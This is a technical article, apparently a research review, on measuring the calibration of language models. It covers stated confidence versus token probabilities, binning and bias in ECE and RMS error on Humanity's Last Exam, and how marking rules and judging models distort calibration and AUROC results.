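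Combining the three contexts with the two kinds of token aggregation gives six ways to make the comparison and widens the range of results. In 9 of the 20 settings under ECE, and 17 under AUROC, stated confidence scores better in at least one of the six comparisons and token probabilities score better in at least one other. These counts ignore sampling noise, so they overstate the number of real reversals.

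Another easy mistake is to measure the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's answer, which makes the confidence score depend on the answer key. In the Guess slot, this lowered mean confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the model tends to give the reference a high probability when its own answer agrees with it. Token probabilities then look better at detecting errors than they would be in use, when nobody has the reference.

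### Stated confidence in supplied answers

None of these tests involved stated confidence, so Kim and Kang examined it separately. They wrote an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model fill in only the probability. The models stated low confidence in absurd answers, with a mean of 0.183 when the answer was the reference answer to a different question.

The models were much less able to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. The researchers supplied the reference answer and, separately, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. On average, the models gave the right answer only 5.6 points more confidence. They gave it more confidence than the wrong answer in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. If ties count as half, as they do in AUROC, the right answer scored higher 55% of the time.

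That is far below the AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers, but the comparisons differ. AUROC mostly pairs answers to different questions, so a model can do well by stating lower confidence on hard questions, even if it can't tell whether a particular answer is right. Each supplied pair contains two answers to the same question, which removes that advantage. The pairs also come disproportionately from hard questions, because at least one other model had to get the question wrong.

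The wording of an answer affected the model's stated confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Supplying the dataset's main form instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. With the alternative form, the model was slightly less confident in the right answer than in the plausible wrong one. The main form is usually closer to what the model would have written, so familiarity may explain the effect of wording.

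When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it also stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own answer than in another model's, and about as much confidence in its own answer as in the reference answer. This resembles the preference for own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, except that here the prompt didn't indicate whose answer it was.

### What this explains about the earlier conflict

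The contexts might explain why the earlier studies disagree. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies containing fifteen comparisons. In nine of the comparisons, the prompt did not ask for confidence when the researchers measured the probability, and in six it did. The study by Tian and colleagues is in the first group and favored stated confidence, while the one by Ni and colleagues is in the second and favored token probabilities. The new experiment shows the same pattern on average when scored by AUROC.

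But this explanation is incomplete. Tian and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer, treating different wordings as equivalent, so an unusual wording would not have lowered their estimate as it lowers a token probability in the bare context. They also relied mainly on ECE, and in the new experiment token probabilities had lower ECE on average than stated confidence in every context. Finally, the earlier study found the clearest advantage for stated confidence in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while the new one includes no closed models.

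The shift was at least as large in bigger models, including three Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral. It was weaker in base models, although several of these often ignored the requested format and so gave few usable answers. The experiment covers only short answers in English, marked by string matching, from models that don't reason at length first. Such reasoning would become part of the text before the answer and could considerably affect token probabilities.

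### Is an output probability a belief?

In their position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that researchers should not expect token probabilities to match accuracy. They distinguish estimating a distribution, such as how often a coin lands heads, from giving the best single response, such as a guess at the next toss.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while one that guesses heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training for accuracy should therefore push the probability of the word "heads" toward 100%, even if the model contains a perfect estimate of the coin's bias. A calibration test would then show 100% confidence and 60% accuracy, an overconfidence of 40 points.

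Wagner and Abend say that two conditions must hold for the probability a model assigns to an unobserved outcome in its text to equal the outcome's real probability. The estimate behind the response must be right, and the model must give responses in proportion to that estimate instead of always choosing the most likely one. Training that rewards good answers does not encourage the model to meet the second condition. They therefore call the usual interpretation of such results as a calibration failure "a category error". They propose asking the model for the probability directly. In the coin example, the most accurate reply is then 60%, so accuracy and honest reporting no longer conflict.

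The reasoning is sound for a model trained purely to give the best response, and it could explain why GPT-4 has a higher ECE after post-training. It is also consistent with the model's good calibration before post-training. Pretraining minimizes the log score on the next token, which a model does best by matching the frequencies in the text. If exam questions in the training text usually come with correct answers, the probabilities of the answer letters can be close to the model's accuracy. Wagner and Abend accept that the two can coincide when the text reports outcomes faithfully, but they consider this uncommon because writers leave out the obvious and focus on the unusual.

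But actual chat models are not pure response predictors. If post-training had moved all the probability to the preferred answer, token probabilities would be equal for right and wrong answers, and their AUROC would be 0.5. Kim and Kang measured an AUROC of 0.757 in the prompt that produced the answers. This weakens the case for discarding token probabilities, though it does not contradict the argument, which is about whether the two quantities should be equal.

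Wagner and Abend concede that the proposed replacement, stated confidence, is often poorly calibrated, but they cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that it is better calibrated than token probabilities. The later experiment doesn't support that as a general rule. Stated confidence had the higher average ECE, and it varied more between different wordings of a right answer than between right and wrong answers. Wagner and Abend attribute such failures to the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training could improve, whereas they think fixing token probabilities would require a different training objective. That may be too pessimistic, since Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of token probabilities after RLHF by changing the temperature, without retraining.

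Calibration metrics can be useful even when they don't settle what a model believes. If a model's token probabilities have an ECE of 0.3, a program that treats them as the chances that its answers are right will make serious errors, whatever the cause. But that ECE is not enough to show that the model would misjudge its chances if asked to state them.

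## Humanity's Last Exam and the choice of bins

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions in which models must state their confidence in each answer. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, created it with nearly 1,000 contributors. Its public leaderboard lists calibration error next to accuracy for almost every model, including recent ones whose developers published no calibration results.

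### From stated confidence to RMS error

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, and how they test models on it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% are in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The model is prompted to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the answer and the confidence from the reply and compares the answer with the reference answer.

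If the reply contains no confidence value, the judge records 100%. A reply that breaks off before the answer would therefore normally count as a wrong answer at full confidence. If this happened to 5% of a model's replies and the others averaged 60% confidence, the recorded mean confidence would be 62%. A UK government code repository describes, under the title *Humanity's Last Exam*, a separate implementation that applies the same rule.

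The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports RMS calibration error and attributes the calculation to code by Hendrycks and colleagues from 2022, with default settings. Dan Hendrycks is also one of the exam's creators. A port of his calibration code to another library, in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, works as follows:

1. Sort the answers from lowest to highest confidence.
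2. Put every 100 consecutive answers in a bin, and add any left over to the last bin.
3. Calculate the RMS error over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

With 100 answers per bin, 2,500 answers make 25 bins. The bin boundaries depend on the confidences the model states. If a model rarely states a confidence below 90%, most of its bins will lie between 90% and 100%.

### Launch results and the filter behind them

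Calibration errors at launch were very large. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had an RMS calibration error of 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 4.1% and an error of 84%, Gemini 1.5 Pro had 4.6% and 88%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had 8.0% and 83%. DeepSeek R1, which was tested only on the questions without images, had an accuracy of 8.5% and an error of 73%.

Scale Labs considers this pattern strong evidence of hallucination in all the models. But the way the creators chose the questions also contributed to the pattern. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model in a filter got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The filter included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

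Such a filter makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 candidate questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. The filter removes those 80 and keeps at most the other 20. The model then answers the exam questions with 80% confidence and gets almost none right.

The filter can't explain all of the overconfidence, though. About 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts (19%) got through it, so each model in the filter must have failed on at least roughly 19% of the attempts. A model that was calibrated over all the attempts could then have had a mean confidence of at most about 81% on the surviving questions, which it would reach by giving 81% to every answer. The mean confidence of o1 on the exam was 93%.

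The filter did not use later models, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes. Faulty reference answers could also inflate their measured overconfidence. Humanity's Last Exam estimates, after two rounds of auditing, that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of the questions. If the reference were wrong in all these cases, a model that knew every right answer would score about 85%.

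### o3 and random confidence

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than its predecessors. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, examined whether o3 was really better calibrated. For comparison, they kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100. All values in the table are percentages.

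| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |

Three of the four models would have had a much lower calibration error if their stated confidences had been random numbers. o3 did slightly better than random, but the researchers did not find the difference significant. o3's stated confidences were spread almost evenly over the range, and a reliability diagram showed no clear relation between them and accuracy. Because models get most HLE questions wrong, a model can reduce its error there by stating lower confidence on every question.

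Low confidence has the opposite effect on easy questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but had a mean confidence of only 84%, for an error of 24%. Han and colleagues then changed the prompt to also ask o3 to explain its confidence. It still didn't, but it stopped giving very low values, and the error fell to 9% while accuracy hardly changed.

### Accuracy limits the error

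In the example of a hundred questions, ECE matched the overconfidence because both gaps had the same sign. The same is true of any model that is overconfident in every bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × (mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin) = mean confidence − accuracy

ECE is the same for any number or placement of bins, as long as no bin has accuracy above its mean confidence. The choice of bins would therefore make little difference to ECE for a model as overconfident as o1.

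The formula also limits how large the error can be. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of such a model can't exceed 100% minus its accuracy. As the model answers more questions correctly, this limit falls, even if the model still gives every answer 100% confidence. RMS error can exceed the limit, because uneven gaps raise it. But a model that gave 100% confidence to every answer would have an RMS error of about 100% minus its accuracy, so that figure is a useful baseline.

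The next table compares reported errors with this baseline. The first five rows use published results for named models, and the last three are the most accurate entries on the current leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported RMS error (%) | RMS error at constant 100% confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78.4 |
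| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 |
| Leaderboard, first | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
| Leaderboard, second | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Leaderboard, third | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |

Calibration error fell by 50 points from GPT-4o (89%) to the current leader (39%). If both models had always stated 100% confidence, with the same accuracies, it would have fallen by 52 points. The lower error is therefore no evidence that the leader is better than GPT-4o at recognizing its mistakes.

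The current leader compares even less favorably with GPT-5, which led the leaderboard in August 2025. The leaderboard was published at the time as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. GPT-5's error of 50% was about two thirds of the baseline for its accuracy, while the current leader's error of 39% is 86% of its baseline.

The second and third entries have almost the same accuracy, so the baseline is about the same for both, but one has a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. This difference must come from the confidences the two models stated. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC or a similar metric, so it is unknown whether the model with the lower error is also better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

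A new version of the exam could also change the calibration errors. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety updated HLE-Rolling, a continually revised version of the exam, correcting questions and replacing some easy ones with harder ones. If models are less accurate on the harder questions but just as confident, their calibration error will rise.

### An error below the possible minimum

The table of four OpenAI models contains an anomaly. Mean confidence minus accuracy is 85 points for o1, but its reported RMS error is only 83. This should be impossible, because the squared RMS error has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

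(RMS error)² = (mean confidence − accuracy)² + variance of the gaps across bins

The RMS error is therefore at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals it only when every bin has the same gap. The errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also too small. o3-mini has an error of 80 and a difference of 82.6 points, and o4-mini has an error of 57 and a difference of 58.9 points. Rounding is too small to explain any of the three cases. It could explain the result for o3, which has an error of 34 and a difference of 34.7 points.

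The port of Hendrycks's code contains a possible cause. It sorts the answers into bins correctly, but the loop that adds up the squared gaps stops before the last bin, which contains the most confident answers. With 25 equal bins, the sum covers only 24/25 of the data, but the code still divides it by the total number of answers. A gap of 85 points in every bin would give √0.96 × 85 ≈ 83.3, which rounds to o1's reported error.

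The calculation also works for o3-mini. About 14% of HLE questions need an image, which leaves about 2,150 text-only questions. These fill 21 bins, the last of which holds about 150 answers. If the gap is 82.6 points in every bin, omitting the last bin lowers the calibration error to 79.7, close to the reported 80. For o4-mini, assuming an equal gap in every bin gives 57.7 instead of the reported 57, but a somewhat above-average gap in the omitted bin would explain the difference.

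Still, pytorch-ood contains a port, and it links to a Hendrycks project other than the 2022 paper that "Humanity's Last Exam" cites. The match makes a skipped bin the likely explanation for the exam's figures but doesn't prove it.

The random baselines suggest that a skipped bin may not be the whole explanation. If confidence is uniformly random, the expected RMS error over all bins is approximately

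√(1/12 + (0.5 − accuracy)²)

where 1/12 is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For o1's accuracy, this gives 51%, but Han and colleagues report 45%. Omitting the top bin lowers the expected value to 48%, which closes half of the difference. For o3, the expected value falls from 41% to 38%, compared with the reported 36%. A single random draw would typically shift these values by less than a point, so some other detail of the calculation may also differ.

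The practical effect is small for the most overconfident models. A calibration error of 85% instead of 83% would lead to the same conclusion about o1. The omission could matter more for a model whose errors are concentrated among its most confident answers, since the code leaves those out.

### Cancellation within a bin

Bins begin to matter once a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to 100 answers, all correct, and 98% confidence to another 100, of which 80 are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%.

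With five bins of equal width, both groups fall in the 80–100% bin, so their errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With ten bins, the groups are in different bins, each with a gap of 18 points, so the ECE is 0.18. The five-bin ECE does not reflect that the model is less accurate on the answers it is more confident about.

Splitting a bin can raise the calculated ECE or leave it the same, but can never lower it. More bins are not always better, though, because small bins have a problem of their own.

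### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives 80% confidence to every answer. In a bin of 100 answers, the number of right answers will rarely be exactly 80. It might be 76 or 83. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance deviations add up instead of canceling. The expected gap is approximately

√(2/π) × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of answers in the bin. For n = 100, it is about 0.03, and for n = 20, about 0.07. Averaging over more bins of the same size doesn't remove the bias, because every bin has a positive expected gap.

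A perfectly calibrated model would also have an RMS error above zero. With bins of 100, the error on HLE would be about 4% if the model's confidence were always 80%, and about 5% if it were always 50%. Someone who expected a calibrated model to score zero would wrongly conclude that this one was miscalibrated.

This bias is strongest when the model is well calibrated. If every bin has a true gap of 50 points, chance makes some gaps slightly larger and others slightly smaller, and the deviations mostly cancel. Sampling noise therefore adds almost nothing to o1's 83% error, and removing it would lower the leaderboard entry's 20% error by only about half a point. But it could account for much of the difference between two models with errors of 3% and 6%, particularly on a test with a few hundred questions.

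According to *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, methods that use bins involve an unavoidable trade-off. Wider bins average out more of the noise but also hide more of the differences within them.

### Equal widths and equal numbers

Researchers usually draw bins in one of two ways. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal parts, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, each contain the same number of answers.

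Equal-width bins work poorly for stated confidence because models often state 90% or more, as the small Qwen2.5 models did in most of their replies. Ten equal-width bins would put all of these replies in the top bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel, and leave too few answers in the other nine bins to measure accuracy reliably. Equal-mass bins divide the crowded part of the scale more finely.

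But equal-mass bins handle ties poorly, and ties are common because models often give round numbers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A single bin containing all the answers would show no error. If the code splits them into ten bins of 100, it has to separate answers with the same confidence, and the result depends on their order. With a random order, the RMS error would be about 3%. In the worst case, all 100 wrong answers end up in the same bin. Nine bins then have a gap of 10 points and one has a gap of 90, for an RMS error of 30%.

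Real answers are unlikely to be in the worst order, but datasets may group questions by subject or difficulty, and that order then affects the calibration error. Keeping tied answers in the same bin avoids the problem but makes the bins unequal in size. Shuffling the answers before sorting at least prevents the dataset's order from affecting the result.

Two researchers could report "RMS calibration error" for the same answers and get different values, because the metric's name doesn't specify which bins it uses. *Calibration Error*, a documentation page for the widely used software library TorchMetrics, also defines an RMS calibration error, but with equal-width bins, 15 by default in the version for binary outcomes.

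Such choices can change which method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared techniques for improving the calibration of image classifiers and found that their ranking depended heavily on the calibration measure. Changing the number of bins affected the ranking less when the bins were adaptive. But in Kim and Kang's comparison of stated confidence and token probabilities, the choice of estimator mattered much less than the prompt.

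### Corrections and intervals

One way to reduce the sampling bias is to subtract the noise that chance alone would be expected to produce. For squared gaps, the correction for each bin is

corrected squared gap = (mean confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

In a bin of 100 answers with 80 right, the correction is 0.0016, the square of 4 points. A calibrated model has an expected corrected gap of about zero. Some bins will have negative values, and the correction works only if the average includes them. The *Uncertainty Calibration Library* provides code for estimates of this type and describes them as more accurate than the standard calculation.

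Another approach uses the data to choose the number of bins, taking the largest number for which accuracy never falls from one bin to the next as confidence increases. Higher confidence should go with higher accuracy, so a reversal between neighboring bins suggests that they are too small and noisy. The method is less suitable when confidence is unrelated to accuracy or when the relation is reversed, as in the example with 82% and 98%.

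Smooth ECE replaces bins with a weighted average in which answers at nearby confidence levels count most. A small change in confidence therefore can't move an answer from one bin to another. The width of the weighting plays a similar role to bin width, and the method calculates it from the data.

*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends cumulative measures, which don't require a bin width. To calculate one, researchers sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of right answers minus the number that the confidences predict. In the example with two groups, the first group has 100 right answers instead of the predicted 82, so the total rises to 18. The second group has 80 instead of 98, so the total returns to zero. The highest point, divided by the 200 answers, is about 0.09. The measure detects the two groups' opposite errors without bins, although its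 value isn't on the same scale as ECE.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would change with a different sample of questions, which none of these corrections shows. They draw 2,500 answers at random from the original 2,500, with repeats allowed, recalculate the error, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. For ordinary ECE, this interval is also biased upward, and it will almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. To compare two models on the same exam, researchers should draw the same questions for both and calculate the difference in error each time, because some of the noise comes from the questions and affects both models.

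The HLE leaderboard gives intervals for accuracy but not for calibration error. The third entry has an accuracy of 46.44% ± 1.96. If a model always gave 100% confidence, its calibration error would be about 100% minus its accuracy, with the same uncertainty of about 2 points. The third entry's calibration error of 51% is close to that baseline, so its interval is probably of similar size. Its difference from GPT-5's 50% could easily be chance, but its difference from the second entry's 20% could not.

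## Marking the same answers by different rules

Changing the correctness rule can change a calibration result even if the answers and their confidences stay the same. This happened in Kim and Kang's experiment with the switch to exact matching. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of rule affects comparisons between confidence measures.

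### Four kinds of rule

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually apart from case and punctuation. It is easy to reproduce but often too strict. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI", which exact match rejects if the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

Containment accepts any answer that includes the reference. This allows answers in full sentences, but if the reference is "Canberra", it also accepts "not Canberra but Sydney".

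Word-overlap scores measure how much wording an answer shares with the reference, and researchers count the answer as right if its score reaches a threshold. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score combines them:

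F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. A threshold of 0.3, which is common in this research, would mark this correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "Charles Dickens", the wrong answer "Charles Darwin" scores 0.5 and would pass.

BLEU, another overlap score, looks for matching sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code gives a BLEU score of zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the question-answering tests they examined have one or two words, so even an answer identical to the reference could score zero.

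A judging model takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being marked, and classifies whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can recognize "the FBI" as equivalent to the reference, but it may reject correct answers when a task has many valid ones. For example, if the task is to write a sentence of exactly ten words, almost every valid sentence has a different meaning from the reference.

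A faulty reference answer can cause any of these rules to mark a response wrongly. For example, TriviaQA lists "(Wild) at" as the answer to a question about what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labeling problems in most of them.

### Choosing the rule to favor a method

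Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 confidence measures on answers from several open-weight models to three question-answering tests (TriviaQA, CoQA and SQuAD). Many of the measures don't produce a number between 0 and 1, so the researchers scored them by AUROC. They found substantial disagreement between ROUGE, BLEU and judging models, though they don't give a single rate for it. On CoQA and SQuAD, the ranking of the confidence measures also depended on whether the answers were marked by word overlap or by judging models.

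The researchers then looked for the rule and settings that most favored each measure. The table shows how often some of the measures ranked in the top three, first with AUROC averaged over several judges and then with the most favorable rule. A measure ranked at random would land there 21% of the time.

| Confidence measure | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favorable rule |
|---|---|---|
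| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (the inverse of length-normalized likelihood) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Someone who wanted to promote the lowest token probability could therefore make it look like one of the better measures instead of one of the worse ones. But ranks can exaggerate the effect, since a small change in AUROC can reorder measures with similar scores.

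Other studies report large changes in AUROC itself. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the AUROC of perplexity for a Mistral model on questions from Google searches was 0.852 with ROUGE-L marks and 0.584 with marks from GPT-4o mini. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower value, but relative to the ROUGE-L value the drop is 31%. For a Llama model on the same questions, the two rules gave nearly equal values, 0.709 and 0.700.

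Even with a single marking rule, the threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which confidence measure performs best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, used ROUGE-L to mark GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 11,322 trivia questions. The probability of the whole answer did worse than the other confidence measures at thresholds below 0.2 but was the best measure at thresholds above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between these thresholds.

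### How marking errors change overconfidence

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer, so it is overconfident by 10 points. Under a strict rule that rejects 15% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, its measured accuracy would be 59.5% and its measured overconfidence 20.5 points. Under a lenient rule that accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, the figures would be 76% and 4 points, so the model would appear about five times as overconfident under the strict rule.

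Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for accuracy. If a is the true accuracy, r the share of right answers that the rule rejects and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then on average

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Subtracting this from mean confidence gives

measured overconfidence = true overconfidence + a × r − (1 − a) × w

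The same rule can therefore exaggerate one model's overconfidence and hide another's. The two kinds of error cancel when accuracy equals w / (r + w). For a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, that accuracy is 75%. Below it, the judge overstates accuracy and makes models look less overconfident than they are. On very hard tests, nearly all marking errors come from accepting wrong answers. A rule that accepts 5% of wrong answers would add 4.5 points to the measured accuracy of a model that is right 10% of the time.

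Marking errors also distort reliability diagrams. If a rule mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model will have a measured accuracy of 82% at 90% confidence and 34% at 30% confidence. It will look overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence.

Researchers can correct the measured accuracy if they know the two error rates:

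a = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − r − w)

For the strict rule above, this gives 0.595 / 0.85 = 0.70. The error rates have to be estimated from a sample of answers marked by people, which adds uncertainty. If the 15% came from checking 100 right answers, the 95% interval for the corrected accuracy would extend about 6 points either way, even with unlimited test questions. Six points is more than half of the overconfidence the researchers want to measure.

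The correction is also harder to apply to ECE, which needs the accuracy in each bin. An average error rate is enough only if the rule errs equally often at every confidence level. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary with the input as a problem for future work.

### Random errors pull AUROC toward chance

AUROC compares pairs of answers, one marked right and one marked wrong. If one of the marks is wrong, the pair really contains two right answers or two wrong ones, so the comparison is a coin toss. If both marks are wrong, the pair is upside down and counts against the confidence measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a rule flips each mark with probability p,

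measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Flipping 10% of the marks lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. A true AUROC of 0.5 doesn't change, because the confidence measure was already no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

This formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a more general version, which simplifies to

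measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

where u is the share of answers marked right that are right, and v the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. For the model with 70% accuracy, the strict rule has u = 1 and v = 0.74, because 10.5 of every 40.5 answers it marks wrong are right. If its errors were random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would become 0.72.

Random errors reduce the differences between confidence measures but, given enough questions, leave their order unchanged. Errors related to confidence can change the order.

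### How answer length creates a false association

Santilli and colleagues tested seven correctness rules with eight confidence measures, four models and four sets of questions. The prompt asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", while the reference answers were usually much shorter. This can create a false association between confidence and correctness:

1. The confidence measure varies with answer length. For example, the probability of a whole answer tends to be lower for longer answers.
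2. The correctness rule makes more errors on long answers. If a one-word reference appears in an answer of L words, the ROUGE-L score is 2 / (L + 1). With a threshold of 0.3, the rule accepts the answer if it has five words and rejects it if it has six.
3. Right answers that are long then have low confidence and are marked wrong. The confidence measure appears to have detected mistakes by the model, when the mistakes were the rule's.

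The effect can make a useless measure look informative. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 35 in each group are right. A measure that gives every short answer high confidence and every long answer low confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the rule marks the short answers correctly but rejects 14 of the 35 right answers among the long ones. It marks 35 short and 21 long answers right, and 15 short and 29 long answers wrong. The AUROC rises to

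(35 × 29 + ½ × (35 × 15 + 21 × 29)) / (56 × 44) ≈ 0.64

A measure that gave long answers the higher confidence would instead fall to 0.36.

Santilli and colleagues included answer length as a baseline in their experiment. It was competitive with the confidence measures when they marked answers by word overlap or by similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when they used models as judges.

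The rules least affected by length were a prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. These two also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers, each marked by four people. ROUGE-L recall came next when an answer had to contain every word of the reference. Extra words don't lower recall, but a model can exploit this by listing several possible answers. The evidence for AlignScore is mixed, since Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked confidence measures differently from every other rule they tried.

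An association between length and wrong answers can be real. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer. When the prompt contained worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. A good marking rule should preserve this information without adding errors that depend on length.

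### The case for judging models, and their errors

Judging models can recognize different wordings of the same answer and, if they give a yes-or-no verdict, need no threshold. They also agree better with people. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people marked 200 answers, and their marks had an agreement score of 0.723 with the judging model and 0.142 with ROUGE. The researchers deliberately included many answers that the judging model and ROUGE marked differently, so the difference would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

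A judge's agreement with people can also hide errors. Santilli and colleagues told human markers to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so the markers' judgments would repeat any mistake in the reference. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with perfect marks 90% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting agreement corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which would be zero for this judge.

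Judges may have their own length bias. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge's errors correlated weakly (0.173) with text length, although the judge was detecting unsupported statements, not comparing answers with a reference. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the confidence measure, because its errors in the two roles may be related. They suggest that when a model states its confidence, vocabulary or writing style might influence both that confidence and the judge.

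Verdicts can change with the judging model, the prompt, or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating AUROC with each of several judges' marks and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between confidence measures. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. All the judging in their experiments cost about $40.

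Averaging across judges makes the result depend less on which judge the researchers pick, but it can't remove errors that all the judges share. If every judge rejects "wild cats" because the reference says "(Wild) at", the average will still be wrong. The researchers estimated the benefit of averaging by repeatedly drawing judges at random from a fixed pool. The standard deviation of an average of four random draws is always half that of a single draw, so the halving doesn't show that the average is closer to the truth.

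Some tasks allow an exact check instead, such as running code against tests or having a program count the words in a sentence. Ielanskyi and colleagues used both kinds of task to check the judges. On the writing task, only the largest judges produced rankings of the confidence measures that were at all similar to those from the exact check, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example instead of the expected answer.

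When answers can't be checked exactly, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to report how often the judge recognizes right and wrong answers, and whether they corrected the results. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better. If people have to mark a sample anyway, researchers might do better to use those marks directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. None was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than the human marks alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

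### Long answers

A short answer is usually right or wrong, but a biography may contain ten claims, nine of them right. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each ten-claim biography it writes, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. If one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong, accuracy is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and the model is overconfident by 45 points. If eight right claims are enough, accuracy is 93%, and the model is underconfident by 13 points. Both results can come from error-free marking, because the two rules define "correct" differently. The model's 80% may refer to something else, such as the share of claims that are right.

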